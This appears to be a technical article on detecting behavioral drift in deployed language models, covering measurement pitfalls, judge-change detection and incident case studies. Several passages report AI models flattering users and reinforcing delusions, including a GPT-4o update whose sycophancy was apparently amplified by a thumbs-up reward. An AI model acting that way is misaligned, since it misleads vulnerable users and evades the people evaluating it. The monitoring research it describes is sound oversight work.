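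The result that drew the most attention was a sharp drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers between March and June. The first version of the paper tested the model on 500 numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that the study had confused capability (what a model can do) with behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt).

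Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This result can be reconciled with Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed numbers with factors below 30 so that a model could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could score well by spotting these easy factors, without being able to test properly whether a number was prime.

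Most of the fall in accuracy seems to come from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March but 4 in June, because by then it answered only yes or no. Without that instruction, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

A coding test had a similar problem. The share of programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version did better than the earlier one, with 70% of its programs passing compared with 52%.

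Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing as a criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. It matters less for behavior monitoring, where the operator is looking for changes in what the model does. They acknowledge that such a change can break software built on the model, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. The objection is still a reason to check that the score measures the intended behavior. For example, a refusal detector that searches for a fixed phrase could report a large change when the model has only reworded its refusals.

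### ChatGPT-5 two months apart

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change in behaviors closer to sycophancy. They used 14 opening messages, some about conspiracy theories and others suggesting mania or psychosis. A second language model played the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

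In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, under the same endpoint name, helpful behavior was far more common. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates. Since both models were tested with the same messages, simulated user and judge, GPT-4o's stable results make it unlikely that a change in the test caused the reversal. Few other studies include such a comparison, although it requires testing only one more model.

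According to OpenAI's documentation, the endpoint points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The reversal therefore shows behavioral drift in the served system, but not a secret change to a frozen version. An auditor who reported only the endpoint's name and the August results would have misled readers about the October model.

The study could find the reversal because it was so large. Kaplan observes that neither this study nor that of Chen and colleagues states how small a change it could have resolved. The standard errors that Kirgis and colleagues give for the October conversations, based on human grades, allow a rough estimate. ChatGPT-5's average score for sycophancy was 0.77 with a standard error of 0.26. If an earlier run were equally noisy and the analyst did not pair the conversations, the minimum detectable change would be

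2.8 × √2 × 0.26 ≈ 1.0

That is larger than the average itself, so the test could not have reliably detected even the complete disappearance of sycophancy. The main problem is that there are only 14 conversations per date. Each has 20 turns, but turns within a conversation depend on each other, so they don't count as independent measurements.

Kirgis and colleagues also held the same conversations through the ChatGPT website, where GPT-4o scored 7.4 for harmful behavior, compared with 12.7 through the API. A fixed probe set run only through the API can therefore track changes there very well but still give the wrong level of a behavior, or miss a change, in the product that most people use.

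### What two dates cannot show

Two measurements can show that a model's behavior differed between two dates, but not how it changed in between. A rise in refusals from 5% to 6% could be a steady drift, the effect of a single update or part of a cycle. Two measurements can also miss a change that was reversed between them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it after about a week, so a comparison of March with June could have found no difference.

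Measurements on only two dates also can't show how much results ordinarily vary from one date to another. Repeating the questions on each date measures the sampling noise, but not the effect of conditions that are constant within a day and differ between days, such as the state of the servers. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the running example, the difference between two distant dates has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7 points, even with unlimited answers. An analyst who counted only the sampling noise could therefore find almost any difference statistically significant by asking enough questions.

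Several smaller studies found changes that could reflect either drift or normal variation between days, which nobody had measured. Tschisgale and Wulff cite their own earlier finding that GPT-4o's scores on some physics problems differed significantly between answers they collected six weeks apart. They also cite a study that tested several models on radiology questions three times, at monthly intervals, and found measurable changes.

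Two or three dates are too few to test for structure left over after fitting a straight line. The line passes exactly through two points, leaving no residuals, and three points leave only one independent residual. Even a long series may not reveal the shape of a small change. In the running example, a one-point step halfway through 90 days looks much like a steady rise, because a straight line captures three-quarters of the variance the step adds. A test for a step on top of the line would detect it only about 68% of the time, even if the analyst knew the step's date in advance.

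## Live traffic: users, judges and servers that change slowly

The refusal rate on live traffic can change slowly for several reasons besides gradual drift in the model, and all of them produce autocorrelated residuals.

| What changes | Typical pattern in the residuals | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics and users | Slow wandering or a trend, often with a 7-day cycle | Refusal rates within each topic, combined with fixed weights |
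| Users adapting to the model | After an update, a jump that fades or a slow climb | Fixed single-turn prompts |
| Staged rollout | Ramp or staircase | Old and new versions on the same day |
| Server load and routing | Daily and weekly cycles from load, bursts or steps from faults | The same prompts on each group of servers |
| Retrieval and tools | Trend as documents age, step when a tool changes | Old requests replayed with saved documents and tool outputs |
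| Judge | Step on the day of an update | The same human-labeled answers, scored again |

Rollouts and server faults change the output for the same input, so from a customer's point of view they are drift in the served system. An engineer deciding whether to withdraw a new model still has to separate their effects from those of the model itself.

### A rise that comes only from the mix of requests

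Take the earlier model that refuses 20% of requests about drug doses and 2% of all others. Suppose the share of drug-dose requests rises steadily over 90 days, from one in six to two in nine. With 500 graded responses a day, the expected counts are:

| | Responses, day 1 | Refusals, day 1 | Responses, day 90 | Refusals, day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 83 | 17 | 111 | 22 |
| Everything else | 417 | 8 | 389 | 8 |
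| All | 500 | 25 | 500 | 30 |

The overall rate climbs from 5% to 6% in a straight line, and a trend regression rejects the hypothesis of no trend about 80% of the time, as it would for a real one-point drift. No test on the daily totals can distinguish this series from one with real drift, because the two have exactly the same distribution.

Reweighting solves the problem if the operator records the topic of each request. The adjusted rate is

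Σ wₖrₖ

where wₖ is topic k's share of traffic in the baseline period and rₖ is that day's refusal rate within the topic. On day 90 this gives (1/6) × 20% + (5/6) × 2% = 5%, so the rise disappears. The adjustment even reduces the noise slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93 points on day 1, because chance variation in the number of drug-dose requests no longer matters. It becomes expensive when a topic nearly vanishes. If only ten requests a day concern drug doses, those ten answers still carry a sixth of the weight, and the daily noise grows to about 2.2 points.

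Reweighting can't correct for changes within a topic. Suppose one in five drug-dose requests asks about lethal doses, and the model refuses 60% of those and 10% of the rest. If the lethal share rises to three in ten, the refusal rate for the topic goes from 20% to 25% and the adjusted rate from 5% to 5.8%, even though the model hasn't changed. Finer categories help, but each then contains fewer responses. The classifier that assigns topics is often a language model too, and updating it can change how requests are categorized.

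There is good evidence that the mix of users and topics changes quickly enough to matter. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. A baseline from the start of January would therefore cover at most 20% of the users active at the end of June. OpenAI describes a shift in topics in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), noting that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

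The best-documented case of a mix effect comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins more and more often. Responses with an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses. When OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, the rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If the affected users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would have fallen by about two-thirds with no change in the model's weights.

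Splitting the traffic also showed that the model itself had changed. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that favored such metaphors.

### Users who adapt

When users adapt to a model, the change in their requests can hide real drift as well as imitate it. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate for every kind of request by a fifth, so that the overall rate goes from 5% to 6%. Some users notice and stop asking about drug doses. Once those requests have fallen from 17% to 12% of traffic, the overall rate is back at 5%. A monitor of live traffic would show only a brief rise, although the model still refuses each kind of request more often than it did before the update.

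The evidence for adaptation is mostly indirect. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that the agent had become worse. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long conversation and starts again from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls with each compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more tools. Average quality could therefore decline because people were using the product differently. In its first statement on the sycophantic GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time.

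Fixed single-turn prompts completely remove the effect of user adaptation, but they also exclude the long conversations where adaptation matters most. Comparing only new users' first requests is a compromise that excludes what users learn from the product, but not what they have heard about it from others.

### Rollouts, servers and tools

During a rollout, if a share w of requests goes to a new version with refusal rate p₁ and the rest to an old version with rate p₀, the overall rate is

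(1 − w)p₀ + wp₁

An operator who logs which version produced each response can compare the old and new versions on the same day, which cancels anything that affects both equally. This works only if users get the new version at random. If paying customers get it first, the comparison also reflects differences between paying and other customers. Large products may have many such changes in progress at once. Tibo reports that the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a feature on for some requests, and was removing 80 more.

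The GPT-4o physics scores are only weak evidence of a daily or weekly cycle in quality that server load might explain, and Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day. There is much stronger evidence that server faults lower quality. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that serve language models, distinguishes loud failures, such as crashes, from silent ones, where the server returns a success code and passes every health check but gives a bad answer. Without continuous checks of the answers, one such bug would look like a vague, intermittent loss of quality. Tibo's team ran the same tests on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and took those machines out of service.

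Most evidence on retrieval and tools comes from classifications and incident reports rather than measurements over time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists stale retrieval, where a system gives the model outdated documents, as a separate failure from model drift and rates both as hard to notice. An operator can test for such causes by saving the documents and tool outputs with each request and replaying them to the current model. If the refusal rate on the replayed requests matches the original rate while the live rate has changed, the model is probably not responsible. Replay works less well for agents, because an agent that takes a different first step soon needs tool outputs that the operator didn't save.

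### Detecting a change in the judge

Li's experiment, which replaced the judge partway through a stream, also tested a method for telling a changed judge from a worse product. The method uses anchor items, which are answers that people rated before monitoring began. These answers and their human ratings stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can change the typical gap between its scores and the human ratings.

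In the main setup there are 200 anchors, and after every fifth live item the current judge re-scores one of them at random. If the judge's score is y and the human rating is h, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1)/2

The baseline g₀ is the average gap over all the anchors at the start. To detect a more lenient judge, an e-process starts at 1 and multiplies its running total after each anchor by

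1 + λ(g − g₀)

where λ is a bet based only on earlier scores. If the judge has not changed, g equals g₀ on average and the expected multiplier is 1. A second version with the sign reversed detects a harsher judge. With five scoring criteria, two directions and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm sounds when any total reaches 2 × 5/0.1 = 100.

A separate group of e-processes monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every live answer, the main judge scores 30% of them, and an alarm means that quality on some topic and criterion has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline. A stricter judge can trigger this alarm too, because it gives lower scores to the same answers. Li therefore combines the two alarms with a guard window of W items:

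- "None" if neither alarm sounds.
- "Judge" if the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the product alarm, or no more than W items after it.
- "System" if the product alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within W items.

Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR), with 60 simulated streams for each condition. The first change was a real version update of the judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made it slightly more lenient. The method returned the verdict "judge" in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, and raised no alarm in the other ten. Detection took a median of 498 items for chatbot answers and 555 for summaries, or roughly 100 and 111 re-scored anchors.

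Li also ran the two older methods on the same anchor scores, the rolling z-test (the ordinary 5% test repeated after every new score) and the calibrated Page–Hinkley detector. Each cell gives the result for chatbot answers, then for summaries.

| Method | False alarms with no change | Lenient new version detected | Stricter instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%; 67% | 73%; 83% | 73%; 83% |
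| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%; 3% | 8%; 40% | 65%; 100% |
| Anchor e-process | 3%; 3% | 97%; 83% | 97%; 100% |

The lenient version's 97% appears to conflict with the 60 correct verdicts out of 60, probably because the comparison leaves out alarms that came before the change. Two such alarms would explain the gap, just as 16 early alarms explain the z-test's 73%.

The 60 correct verdicts are good evidence that the method detects a changed judge, but not that it can tell a changed judge from a changed product. The product monitor looks only for falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so a "system" verdict was very unlikely in any case. The stricter instructions are a better test because they lower scores. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly gave a "system" verdict for 29 of 120 streams of chatbot answers with a changed judge. With a window of 300 items, it did so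 for ten. For summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the longer window reduced the number of wrong verdicts from five to zero.

The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twentieth item, it detected the lenient version in only 7% of streams. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the same small set led to a "system" verdict in 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. The full setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item.

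Li names several limits. Human ratings can go out of date if standards change. The anchors are pooled across topics, so a change that affects only the judge's ratings of computer code is harder to detect. If the judge and the product change together, the verdict is "judge" by design, so the operator has to recalibrate the judge before looking for a fault in the product.

For a refusal monitor, 200 anchors would be too few, because a judge that starts to flag one more response in 100 changes the labels of only about two of them. In Kaplan's check, the judge changed 1.5% of its labels when it rescored the same replies. If another 1% change in one direction, the paired formula N = 7.84 f/δ² gives 7.84 × 0.025/0.01², so detecting the change takes about 2,000 human-labeled responses. An operator that hosts an open-weight judge can avoid silent updates but still has to replace the judge eventually.

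### Probe sets, reference models and covariates

A fixed probe set rules out changes in users but doesn't identify the cause of any remaining change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies that build on hosted models keep a separate probe set for each kind of risk, each with a required pass rate. They note that a customer can't tell from outside whether a change came from new weights, a safety policy, the servers or ordinary randomness. For example, a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so it could be ordinary randomness. A test that always fails in 10% of runs would still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

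A pinned reference model has frozen weights and answers the same live prompts as the monitored model. Ideally, it is an open model running on the operator's own servers. The same judge labels both models' responses, and the operator tracks the difference between their refusal rates. A shift toward riskier requests, or a stricter judge, should raise both rates by similar amounts, so the difference should change little.

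How much this helps depends on how similarly the two models react. In the running example with the harmless confounder, the minimum detectable drift over 90 days is 1.8 points. Suppose the reference model also answers 500 prompts a day, with equal and independent sampling noise.

| Confounder's effect on the reference model, relative to the monitored one | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.4 points |
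| Half as large | 1.6 points |
| None | 2.1 points |

A reference model that doesn't react to the confounder makes drift harder to detect, because it adds its own noise without removing the confounder's effect. An operator can check in advance whether the reference reacts similarly by comparing the two models' refusal rates topic by topic. The reference also has to stay fixed in practice. If it runs on the same servers as the monitored model, a software update may change both, and the difference between their results would hide a fault that users experience.

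Adding covariates to the trend regression is the cheapest option. With the share of drug-dose requests, zₜ, as a covariate, the regression becomes

yₜ = a + bt + γzₜ + uₜ

In the worked example γ is 0.18, the gap between the two refusal rates, and the rise of 5.6 points in zₜ accounts for the full one-point increase. But if zₜ rises in a straight line, the regression can't separate b from γ. Even if time explains only 90% of the variation in zₜ, the standard error of the trend grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.9), or 3.2, and the minimum detectable drift without other confounders rises from 1.0 to 3.2 points. Reweighting avoids this problem because it uses the difference between topics within each day.

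Adjusting for covariates that the model influences is risky. Tibo's team modeled how many users returned each hour as a function of model version, time of day, server group, hardware and subscription plan, among other things. Unlike time of day, conversation length and how often users retry can change with the model's behavior. If a model starts refusing more and users give up sooner, a regression that adjusts for conversation length may remove part of the drift the operator wants to find.

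### What the companies' metrics showed before users complained

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded some of Claude's responses. According to a condensed copy of Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more followed on August 25 and 26. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes dropped the most likely next token. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

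Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs.

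A refusal monitor like the one in the running example would probably have missed the routing bug too. If misrouted requests had ended in refusal ten percentage points more often than others, the overall refusal rate would have risen by 0.08 points for most of August and by 1.6 points in the worst hour. In a single day, the monitor can reliably detect only changes of about 2.7 points or more. Misrouted conversations also tended to stay on the wrong servers, so affected responses came in clusters and added noise. Testing each group of servers separately would have worked better. Anthropic has since planned continuous evaluations on its production systems.

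The sycophantic GPT-4o update had a different cause, since OpenAI deliberately replaced the model. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. Evaluations before the release generally looked good, and users in a small randomized trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. Early usage, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear by April 27. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on April 28.

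None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. If one had, a large change would have been easy to detect. With 500 graded responses a day, a monitor would need less than a day of data in each window to detect a rise in sycophantic responses from 20% to 30%. The metrics OpenAI did have may have improved as sycophancy increased, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the sycophancy.

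Two accounts from 2026 describe similar delays. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
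- From April 16 to 20, an instruction to keep answers short.

The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on a score near 50%, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,400 answers per version to detect it reliably.

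The API was unaffected throughout, so an auditor sending it fixed prompts would have found nothing. Single-turn prompts would have missed the second problem even inside the product, because it appeared only after a long pause in a session.

ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" took even longer to explain. OpenAI counted the word only after users complained about ChatGPT's tone in November 2025, and found that its use had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The increase didn't look alarming at the time, and the company found the cause only after another rise with GPT-5.4. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar experience at a smaller operator, reviewing eight weeks of failures in one agent system with thousands of automated tests. The tests prevented none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

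Complaints can reveal problems that no metric covers, but their number is a poor measure of drift because it grows with the number of users and with how easy it is to complain. After Tibo's team improved the feedback command in Codex and encouraged people to use it, the team sorted through more than 100 reports a day in a week when it found no single large fault.
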